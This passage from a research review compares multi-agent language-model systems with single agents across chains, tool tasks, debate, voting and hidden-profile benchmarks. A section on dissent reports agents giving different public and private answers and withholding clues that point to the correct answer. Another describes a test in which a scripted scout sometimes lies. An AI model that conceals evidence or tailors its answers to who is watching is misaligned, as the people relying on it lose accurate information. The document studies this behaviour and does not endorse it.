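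Its prompts limit what information it can lose, because each worker receives the original question, the full plan and the outputs of all earlier steps. Workers don't receive the reasoning behind those outputs, including the options that earlier workers considered and dropped. Since all the workers run the same model, this is selection loss, and a longer message could prevent it. The prompts also call for succinct outputs from the workers, which makes omissions more likely. They forbid the final aggregator to solve the question itself, which bars it from correcting any mistakes it finds.

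Tran and Kiela searched the thinking text for the correct answer, which gives a partial measure of the loss. Of the 124 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly only as a single agent, the chain wrote the right answer in its thinking in 23 cases but failed to return it. The single agent made the same error on 9 of the 72 questions that only the chain got right. The difference of 14 accounts for about a quarter of the chain's deficit of 52 questions. For Qwen3, the percentages they report imply 27 and 11 such cases, a difference of 16 out of a deficit of 36 questions.

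This count could be too high, because the answer may have appeared in the thinking only as one of several candidates and never been identified as correct. It could also be too low, because the search wouldn't detect cases where a worker left out an intermediate fact that a later worker needed to find the answer.

For the other 101 Gemini questions, the right answer never appeared in the chain's thinking. Tran and Kiela attribute such failures to drift, and describe the single agent as staying closer to the question. On the questions that only the single agent answered correctly, the chain considered an average of 10.3 people, places and other entities, compared with 5.9 for the single agent. But a worker may drift because it can't see why its predecessor rejected an option, so drift and lost information aren't separate here.

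Prompts can matter as much as the number of agents. In a variant of the single agent, Tran and Kiela asked the model to identify ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. On MuSiQue at a budget of 100 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 26.3% to 35.2%, compared with 27.2% for the chain. At 10,000 tokens, the same instruction raised Gemini's score by 3.1 points but lowered Qwen3's by 2.3. A change of wording can therefore produce differences as large as the three or four points that may separate two designs.

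### Corrupted reasoning

Tran and Kiela predicted that a chain of agents could outperform a single agent that made poor use of its context. To test this, they ran Qwen3 on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens and damaged the text by deleting words, masking them, replacing them with random tokens or adding irrelevant sentences.

| Damage to the thinking text | Single agent | Sequential chain |
|---|---|---|
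| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The chain of agents did better than the single agent when most of the text was masked or replaced, but worse when much of it was deleted or sentences were added. Tran and Kiela conclude that a structured chain works better when misleading text surrounds the relevant information.

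The experiment is only loosely related to long or messy contexts, though. The program left the question intact and damaged the model's own thinking after it was written, just before the model answered. With 70% of its thinking replaced, the single agent scored 20.0%, the same as with only 100 thinking tokens. The chain scored 22.5%, close to its own 100-token result of 22.0%. Heavy damage may have made the thinking useless. The chain would then have kept its small advantage because of its workers' extra outputs, which the program didn't damage.

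### Tasks that need tools

Several agents have little work to divide when a question can be answered from memory. Kim and colleagues instead tested agents on tasks that required them to search, use software or act in a game. The journal version of their study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), covers 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five agent designs and three model families. All designs had the same prompts, tools and compute budget. The preprint defines that budget as a maximum total number of iterations, so token use could still vary.

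In the preprint, a single agent averaged 34.9% on financial analysis, and a team with a central coordinator averaged 63.1%. On PlanCraft, which involves making objects in the game Minecraft, the single agent averaged 56.8% and the coordinated team 28.2%. Workers whose outputs a program merely joined scored 17.0%. The effects on web research and office tasks were much smaller, and the best team gained about three points on each.

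The execution records suggest why the results differ so much. In financial analysis, the single agent searched sources one at a time and covered too few of them, while a team could search several at once. A team can then have information from documents the single agent never opened, so Tran and Kiela's inequality doesn't determine which should do better. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. The coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Dividing the task this way was wasteful, but the example doesn't show that any message left out something important.

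According to the journal version, the single agent's score was the most robust predictor of whether a team would help. When that score was above a threshold, which the preprint puts at 45%, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. The threshold correctly predicted the effect in 94% of validation configurations on two benchmarks, one for software repair and one for command-line tasks. However, Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance, or 41% with a capability measure tied to the tasks, and they call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

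In an earlier account of the same project, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (January 2026), Kim and Liu wrote, based on 180 configurations, that smarter models accelerate the need for multi-agent systems when the design suits the task. The later results suggest that a better model has less to gain from a team on a given task. A team could still help on harder tasks, where the better model working alone again scores below the threshold.

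### Wider comparisons

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six published multi-agent workflows with a single agent on ten benchmarks of mathematics, reading, coding and other skills. Their framework, BenchAgent, ran every system on GPT-4.1 with the same tools and scoring. It limited the steps in each agent run but not the number of runs, so token use varied greatly. The last column of the table below applies Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule to the totals.

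| System | Accuracy | Tokens compared with the single agent | Gain at equal tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 | |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 | Open |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 | None shown |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 | None shown |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 | Open |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 | Open |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 | Open |

Five of the six workflows scored lower than the single agent, but three of those five used less than half as many tokens. The sixth, EvoAgent, which adjusts its agents' instructions as it runs, outscored the single agent in all three repetitions. About two-thirds of its advantage came from BBH, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, where it scored 94.6% and the single agent scored 78.3%.

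One multi-agent result counts as a gain under the rule. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching and reading files, the multi-agent system Jarvis solved 77 tasks and the single agent solved 62, and Jarvis used 28% fewer tokens. Fu and colleagues ran this comparison only once, so part of the difference may be luck.

Fu and colleagues also examined how answers changed inside ChatEval, in which several agents with different roles discuss a problem. On 371 school mathematics problems, the final output was wrong in 36 cases where the first agent had been right, and right in 6 where the first agent had been wrong. The net loss of 30 answers is about 8 percentage points, close to ChatEval's total deficit of 8.9 on that benchmark. In one example, the correct answer appeared in the agents' responses but not in the final output. Expression loss can't explain these failures, because the first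 agent had already put the correct answer into words. They look like selection and interpretation losses, although Fu and colleagues caution that their analysis doesn't establish causes.

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six frameworks in which software designs or configures the team of agents with self-consistency, a method that draws several answers from one model and takes the most common. On science, coding and web research, self-consistency with five answers generally did better than the frameworks, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was difficult mathematics, where some frameworks improved the results of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

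The choice of baseline made a large difference. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated from their data that the frameworks trailed a single answer by 0.7 points on average and the vote of five by 4.1. In his wider audit of nine studies, a multi-agent system beat one answer from a single agent in 123 cases, but 53 of those wins became ties or losses when the single agent could also draw several answers.

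These losses are weak evidence about the effect of passing text between agents, because many of the automatic systems barely divided the work. In DyLAN, one of the six, GPT-5 agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Another framework, AFlow, produced 14 workflows, half of which ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. Such a system is a compute-heavy form of self-consistency, and its score doesn't depend much on what the agents tell each other.

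Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that suits being divided among agents. Each problem contains a long table of share prices and several investors' transactions, and the system has to work out which investor reached a given profit first or last. GPT-5 with self-consistency scored 57.0%, while a hand-designed team of agents scored 96.5% at a similar cost. In the team, one agent read the problem's structure, others extracted the relevant prices for each investor, and others did the calculations from those short extracts.

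This is the largest gain from division at roughly equal compute in any of these studies, and it shows that dividing work between agents can help when it keeps irrelevant material out of an agent's context. But the divided system also had a plan supplied by the researchers and an ordinary Python program that assigned the work and made the final comparison between investors, both of which the single agent lacked. GPT-4o didn't benefit from the same design because it kept making errors in retrieval and calculation.

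### Isolating the boundary

To isolate the effect of the boundary between agents, an experiment has to keep the plan, prompts and budget the same and change only what each agent can see. Tran and Kiela's main comparison doesn't do this, since their single agent has no planner and receives different instructions. Kim et al. and Fu et al. compare whole designs, so their scores combine the effects of all the differences between those designs.

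*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) deals with the problem of poor prompts. It used the same 7B model in every role and set the budget by the number of calls a single agent needed to search for better instructions. Several agents showed no advantage over one. The tests covered only household tasks and online shopping in simulated environments. A small model may also be worse than a large one at writing or reading messages.

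*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the boundary between agents. It studies workflows in which all agents run the same model and differ only in their instructions, tools and position. A single agent can therefore play each role in turn within one conversation. The roles and their order stay the same, but each role can see everything the earlier ones wrote, and all of them share one KV cache. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, the single agent matched the separate agents.

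If the boundaries between copies of a model lowered the score on those tasks, removing them should have raised it. Matching scores suggest either that the messages already contained nearly everything the next agent needed, or that the longer shared context did about as much harm as the boundaries. They also mean that a developer could use a single agent and avoid the computation of rereading the same text.

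The reverse experiment would give each worker in Tran and Kiela's chain its predecessors' full thinking text as well as their outputs, and keep the plan, the prompts and the thinking budget unchanged. This would show how much of the gap between the chain and the single agent comes from lost information. If the chain then matched the single agent, the omitted reasoning would be the cause. If it still trailed by three or four points, the cause would be the plan, the prompts or the way the workers use what they read.

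## Debate between models that hold the same information

In a multi-agent debate, every agent reads the whole question before they exchange answers. A message can therefore give an agent something another agent worked out, but not a fact that only the other agent had. Researchers can run the debate with and without the exchange, but the comparison only tests the value of sharing what agents worked out.

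### The procedure and its first results

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure that many later studies follow:

1. Several copies of one model answer the question independently.
2. A program copies each agent's response, including its reasoning, into the other agents' prompts and asks for an updated answer.
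3. The agents revise their answers, and the exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

In one of their examples, two agents had to work out how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent accepted that there were 140 rubies but made a new mistake about the emeralds and answered 560. It agreed on 595 only after another exchange.

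Du and colleagues ran the main tests with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds, on 100 problems of each kind.

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent that criticises and revises its answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate's lead over voting is small enough to be chance on the school problems, but not in arithmetic. Debate sometimes reached the right answer when every agent had started with a wrong one, which a vote on the initial answers can't do. The comparison gave debate an advantage, though, because each voter answered only once while each debater wrote a new answer in every round.

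The scores also depend on how a program extracts the answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) repeated the school mathematics test with Qwen2.5-7B and told the agents to put their final answer in a fixed format. Voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. When they instead used the original study's method of finding the answer in the text, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. The older method marked many correct answers wrong, and this lowered the voting score more. Because they used a different model, this doesn't prove that the 2023 result came from the same error.

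### Voting with the same number of answers

For a fair comparison with debate, self-consistency should vote over as many answers as the debaters write in total. Three agents that each answer in three rounds write nine answers, so self-consistency should also use nine.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, using 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion weights. The table shows average accuracy.

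| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU exam questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer on three of the four tasks, but it never clearly beat the vote and did significantly worse than the vote on common-sense questions. The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the agents also had to read one another's responses.

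In an earlier version of these results, debate was 1.8 points behind. Ferreira and colleagues then found that long debates were overflowing the models' context windows without warning, and the average deficit disappeared when they fixed this. Other studies that report a loss from debate may have the same fault.

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote that used only the five initial answers and therefore less compute. Across seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. Qwen's entire difference came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate averaged 73.4%. Three GPT-4 agents that debated for one round scored within one point of the vote on each of four benchmarks.

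A debate also gives each agent a second attempt, which could improve its answer even without messages from other agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of the messages from that of the second attempt, using teams of ten small models. On difficult arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% after debate, 61.0% when each agent revised its own answer alone, and 63.2% when the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. The program cut each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens before passing it on, so the debaters had less information to use than in most studies. Selection loss may therefore explain part of the low debate score, and an experiment with 7B and 8B models doesn't show how larger models would read the same messages.

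Some results favour debate. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that agents that negotiated a shared conclusion generally did better than agents that voted when the models had 30 billion weights or more. With 8-billion-weight models, voting did better. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, cites work by Wunderlich and colleagues that compared debate with self-consistency at equal budgets and found that debate did better at some budgets and self-consistency at others. Tran and Kiela's results with thinking tokens were similarly mixed. Most of the tests use small or older models, partly because strong models make few mistakes on standard benchmarks for debate to correct.

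Longer debates don't seem to help much. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests of mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first exchange and then stayed level through five rounds. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that three agents became less accurate on questions needing several steps of reasoning as the debate lengthened from one round to ten.

### Why an exchange can leave accuracy unchanged

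Choi and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, debate doesn't change how likely an agent is, on average, to be right. They represent an agent's belief as a tally. If the correct answer has $a$ points out of a total of $A$, the agent gives it with probability $p = a/A$. In each round, the agent reads $N$ answers, including its own, and adds one point for each. If $c$ of them are correct, its new belief is

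$$p' = \frac{a + c}{A + N}.$$

When every agent starts with the same belief $p$, the expected number of correct answers is $Np$. Since $a = Ap$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Ap + Np}{A + N} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The belief can rise or fall in any one debate, but the rises and falls cancel out on average.

Suppose five agents each split 5 points of belief between two answers, giving 3 to the correct one and 2 to the wrong one, so each answers correctly 60% of the time. Each agent then adds one point for every answer given, including its own. If four agents answer correctly, every agent's belief in the correct answer rises to (3 + 4) / (5 + 5) = 70%. If only one does, it falls to 40%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, it stays at 60%.

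| Method | Answers written | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 60.0% |
| Vote of five agents | 5 | 68.3% |
| Vote of the same five after one round of debate | 10 | 66.7% |
| Vote of nine independent answers | 9 | 73.3% |

All of the improvement comes from the vote. Debate makes the vote slightly less reliable, because all five agents then share a belief, which chance has strengthened or weakened. The extra answers work better as independent votes than as input to a discussion.

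The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, but it can fail if they're arranged in a line or a ring. The update rule also counts answers without weighing the arguments for them, so it omits the main reason for holding a debate, which is that sound arguments should move agents more than unsound ones.

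Real agents don't follow the rule exactly. Over five rounds in Choi and colleagues' records, the average Qwen debater's accuracy stayed at about 80% on medical questions but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong GPT-4o agents that saw a correct answer adopted it more often than correct agents adopted a wrong one. The difference was 8.75 percentage points after adjusting for how many peers supported the original answer.

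The number of peers on each side still had a large effect. Hao and colleagues constructed the answers of four peers and varied how many were correct. With one correct peer, agents were right 14.0% of the time, so they did not reliably recognise a correct solution when they saw one. Their accuracy rose to 61.2% with two correct peers and 89.2% with three.

Debate is no longer neutral when a checker can recognise correct answers. Choi and colleagues simulated such a checker by using the answer key, which a real system wouldn't have, to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, the average score was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for the vote. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) estimates a similar upper limit for debates between models from different companies. A majority vote was right in 74.3% of cases, and a checker that spotted every correct minority would have raised this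 to 84.3%. For some tasks a program can do the checking, for instance by running tests on code. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), the debaters are prompted to verify the other agents' answers before they give a new one.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents with different evidence, because their answers are more than extra samples from the same belief. Training could also change the update rule. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to debate and uses a vote on the initial answers as its main baseline. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' theorem with one by Hu and colleagues, who start from different assumptions and prove that debate can beat the initial vote. The two theorems are compatible because they describe agents that learn from messages in different ways.

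### Influence and shared mistakes

If debaters copy one another, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral et al., 2026) tested three small models by having three copies of each debate. In a control, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. Debate scored about one point higher than a vote on the initial answers with two of the models, and the gain with the third was too small to distinguish from chance. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common in debates than in the control. Over twelve rounds of debate, the three copies came to provide roughly as much independent evidence as one agent.

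Other agents' responses often influence an agent before it has reasoned about them. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the other responses. Among the Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their answers in a debate, 65.4% already gave their eventual answer at that point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answers when working alone. The reasoning that follows may therefore serve more to justify the answer than to produce it.

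Models don't always change their answers to agree with each other, however. Qian had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate political and social questions with no correct answer. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement the models expressed, but at least 92% of their final choices matched their initial ones.

Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, argue that exchanging full solutions destroys the variety that makes a mixed team useful. They used optimisation tasks, such as packing circles into a square, in which a program scores each solution. Each team contained either copies of one model or a mix of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how much interaction changed the score compared with independent work, where a trivial solution scores 0 and the best known scores 1.

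| Form of interaction | Copies of one model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Each agent revises the previous solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| A reviewer criticises and a refiner revises | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Independent proposals, then one agent combines them | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Interaction helped teams of copies of the same model and hurt mixed teams, except when agents made their proposals without seeing one another's. The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. Ann and colleagues report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229, but this happened when an agent combined the independent proposals. The solutions from debate were 0.312 apart. More than half of the difference between the two kinds of debating team comes from a single task, and most results are based on five runs per task.

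Two other tasks suggest when criticism is useful. In a knapsack problem, which limits the total weight of the chosen items, mixed teams that debated produced a valid solution in 10 of 10 runs, and copies of one model in 2. In a problem that requires a set with no three evenly spaced numbers, the mixed teams succeeded in none of 10 runs, and the copies in 6. Ann and colleagues' explanation is that a critic can easily see that a knapsack is too heavy and name an item to remove, whereas an evenly spaced triple is hard to find.

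Agents can also share mistakes without any discussion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

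Shared errors limit what voting or debate can achieve. In a simple example from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, each answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and the correlation between errors is $\rho$. The group's error rate can't fall below $\rho\varepsilon$, however many answers it collects. If each answer is wrong 40% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, the floor is 12%.

### What debate reveals about text

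Debate can fail to beat voting for reasons other than lost information. In Choi and colleagues' theoretical model, every agent reads every answer perfectly, and debate still doesn't change the expected belief. Debaters have the same question and usually the same weights, so comparing debate with voting mostly measures the effects of repeated sampling and the agents' influence on one another.

In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues varied the message and kept the rest of the debate the same. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 difficult exam questions, and a vote on those answers was right 76.22% of the time. When the agents disagreed on a question, each answered it again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time.

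| What the agent saw from the others | Individual accuracy where agents had disagreed | Accuracy of the vote on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Their answers | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% |

The messages conveyed something useful, since individual accuracy rose. The vote already combined the agents' answers, so it didn't improve. Compared with having each agent reconsider alone, having them read each other's reasoning corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

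Expression loss probably does not explain that result. The agents were copies of one model, and in the third condition they had the question and each other's written reasoning, so text should have lost almost nothing and a richer channel would have added little. The agents may still have misread the reasoning or given it too little weight.

A successful debate is equally weak evidence that text loses nothing. In the gem problem, the first agent needed only the number of emeralds and the correct total, and a knapsack critic needs only to name one item. The debate could succeed even if much of the sender's internal state never reached the receiver.

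An experiment to test the text interface would have to keep the first answers and the receiver the same and change only the message. The conditions should include no message, a message about another question, the bare answer, the answer with a probability, the full reasoning, and internal states. CIPHER, in which models debate through averaged embeddings, comes close to part of this design, but it also changed how the sender reasoned. Another condition should give the receiver its own second attempt as the message, to show whether it needs another agent.

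Even then, a receiver may do badly because it handles a message poorly, and not because the message lacks information. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) separates these causes. Let $R(0)$ and $R(1)$ be the receiver's expected loss without and with the message, and let $R^\star(0)$ and $R^\star(1)$ be the lowest losses that any receiver with the same limits could reach. Then

$$R(0) - R(1) = \underbrace{R^\star(0) - R^\star(1)}_{\text{gain}} - \underbrace{\Big(\big[R(1) - R^\star(1)\big] - \big[R(0) - R^\star(0)\big]\Big)}_{\text{tax}}.$$

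The gain is what the message could contribute to a receiver that used it as well as possible. The tax is the extra error from using the message badly, for example because irrelevant text distracts the receiver. If internal states work better than text, the reason may be a larger gain or only a smaller tax. A fair comparison would therefore train the receiver to use both kinds of message, which Wu and colleagues' test of Draft-KV didn't do.

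A debate experiment in which all the agents have the same question measures only how well they pass on results that each could have worked out alone. To make the messages necessary, the experimenter has to give the agents different facts.

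## Facts divided between agents

Psychologists have used hidden profile tasks since Stasser and Titus introduced them in 1985. In these tasks, all members of a group share some facts that favour the wrong choice. Each member also has private facts, and the right choice becomes clear only when members exchange messages to combine what they know.

Suppose four agents must hire one of two engineers, Ana or Ben. All four know three points in Ben's favour and one in Ana's. Each agent also knows one point in Ana's favour that the others don't, such as that she once led a larger team. If every point counts equally, an agent's choice depends on how many of these private facts the others share with it.

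| What the agent knows | Points for Ana | Points for Ben | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared facts and its own private fact | 2 | 3 | Ben |
| The same, plus one other agent's private fact | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| The same, plus two others' private facts | 4 | 3 | Ana |
| Everything | 5 | 3 | Ana |

Before the discussion, all four agents prefer Ben. A vote can't correct this, no matter how many answers each agent contributes. If the agents exchange only their votes, each learns that the other three agree with it, which makes Ben look like an even better choice. The group will choose Ana only if the agents mention their private facts and give enough weight to the ones they hear.

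People often fail to pool facts that are divided between them. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication between agents, cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. They found that when facts were divided, groups talked much more about shared facts than private ones, and chose correctly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

### Groups of four

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a hidden profile experiment, in which the facts were divided among a group of four agents. Each group discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, investments or properties, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts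 was right nearly every time.

Four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. Most of the models' scores were therefore no better than chance, although each group had all the facts it needed.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profile tasks. The researchers wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidates. They kept the 57 candidates that GPT-4.1 answered correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's share.

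In one task, the agents must choose where to evacuate a village. The shared facts describe a city across a bridge and a town through a tunnel, both ready to take people in, and a hill whose walking trails are blocked by mud. The first agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving only the driveway up the hill. But the third agent doesn't know about the fire, so it has little reason to think the truck's destination matters.

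Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. On average across the models, 30.1% of agents chose correctly after a group discussion, compared with 80.7% of single agents that had all the facts. On the three tasks they had written themselves, the researchers also tested people in groups of four.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
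| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. So people also lose a lot in the exchange, even though they could chat for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

HiddenBench makes sharing harder than it would be in most real systems. The agents don't know that their facts differ, whereas a developer who knew that the agents had different files would presumably tell them so. They are also asked to reply in one or two sentences. In the evacuation task, each agent has seven shared facts and one private one, so an agent that mentioned two at random would include the private fact only a quarter of the time.

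When Li and colleagues forced the agents to disclose their private facts, accuracy rose to between 93 and 98%. Single agents given all the facts averaged 80.7%, but that average includes weak models, one of which scored 43.5%. Structuring the discussion without forcing disclosure raised accuracy to between 73 and 80%. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them, and most of the original failures came from facts that no agent mentioned.

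### Sharing evidence and using it

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured the two kinds of failure separately. In their hidden profile task, each message contained a recommendation and at most one private clue. They recorded how often the group shared enough clues to settle the answer, and how often it answered correctly when it had. Groups almost never succeeded without enough shared evidence, so their accuracy roughly equals the product of the two rates. A group that shares enough evidence half the time can't do much better than 50%, however well it reasons.

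Reasoning models, which think before they answer, made better use of the evidence, but they tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, used the decisive clues less well but shared more of them, and it gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did.

An agent can withhold its opinion as well as its evidence. In each round, Mansuri and colleagues asked every agent for a public answer and, in a separate query, for an answer that no other agent would see. They counted an agent as withholding dissent if its last private answer differed from the majority answer it gave in public. The comparison shows whether an agent's answer depends on who will see it, though the private answer may not be what the agent "really" believes.

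They then worked out when a correct minority can win over a group. Let $c$ be the share of disagreements that agents withhold, and $a$ the share of those cases in which the agent's private answer also switches to the majority's. Let $\gamma$ be the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents to the right answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents that are privately right by

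$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The term $ca$ represents correct agents that conform and change their minds, and $(1-c)\gamma$ represents agents that open disagreement corrects. The correct answer spreads if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which requires

$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, for example, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, so the correct answer spreads as long as agents withhold fewer than about 55% of their disagreements.

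In tests with nine models, groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rose above their own threshold. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Turning off a model's reasoning also increased the gain from discussion, because its agents then adopted the majority's answer less often.

The formula doesn't account for facts, however, which matters in a hidden profile. It underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start, and Mansuri and colleagues found that these recoveries happened when private clues reached the other agents. Of four models, only GPT-4o mini did better when agents had to state every disagreement. The other three already gave much the same answers in public as in private. If an agent honestly reports a wrong answer, the other agents still don't have its clue.

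Getting agents to argue has mixed effects. In a 2025 version of their paper, Li and colleagues varied the tone of the discussion from very cooperative to very hostile. The share of agents that chose correctly rose from 17.8% to 33.9%, but no group reached a correct majority under the most hostile instructions. Moderately cooperative instructions produced the most correct majorities, in 20.0% of groups.

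Making agents trust one another more would not be enough either. Anthropic also tested a listener that had to make 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the listener could in principle notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. It had to learn to ignore that scout, whereas an agent in a hidden profile has to take a lone dissenter seriously. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, but that of the Sonnet models, a smaller line of Claude models, fell to 62%.

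### Computing with divided data

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed one difficulty of a hidden profile by telling the agents that none of them had enough information to solve the task alone. A program split the data for 30 computing problems equally among 2 to 100 agents. Depending on the version of the test, the agents could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or use shared files, and they decided for themselves what to share.

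The problems come in three levels. In the first, the agents can combine one result from each agent's share of the data, such as its largest number. In the second, which includes calculating running totals, an agent depends mainly on its neighbours' data. In the third, which includes sorting a list, an agent may need data from any other agent.

DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the three open models. On average, 36.9% of its agents submitted the right answer, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100, and from 62.0% on the first level to 11.7% on the third.

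A single agent with all the data did better than agents that each held part of it. On problems sized for two agents, GPT-OSS-120B scored 96.7%, 90.0% and 80.0% alone on the three levels, and 82.0%, 62.0% and 41.0% as a pair. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the pair's scores here average 61.7%, while the paper's overall results give the same model only 34.4% with two agents. The single agent also did worse as the data grew, scoring 20.0% on first-level problems sized for 100 agents, where the team scored 10.0%.

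Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are good at exchanging information but bad at reasoning with it, partly on the grounds that answers were often nearly right. On the first level, DeepSeek scored 88.0% when close answers counted and 62.0% when they didn't. But a near miss doesn't show that an agent had all the data, because an agent that counts items using reports from 97 of 100 agents will also come close.

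Their review of 301 runs gives more direct evidence. Of these, 153 succeeded, and a failed run could have more than one fault.

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent answered before it had enough data | 112 | It had heard from only 28 of 100 agents |
| Agents gave different answers | 90 | A team of 100 submitted 12 different answers |
| An agent had all the data but calculated wrongly | 86 | It submitted 619 instead of 620 |

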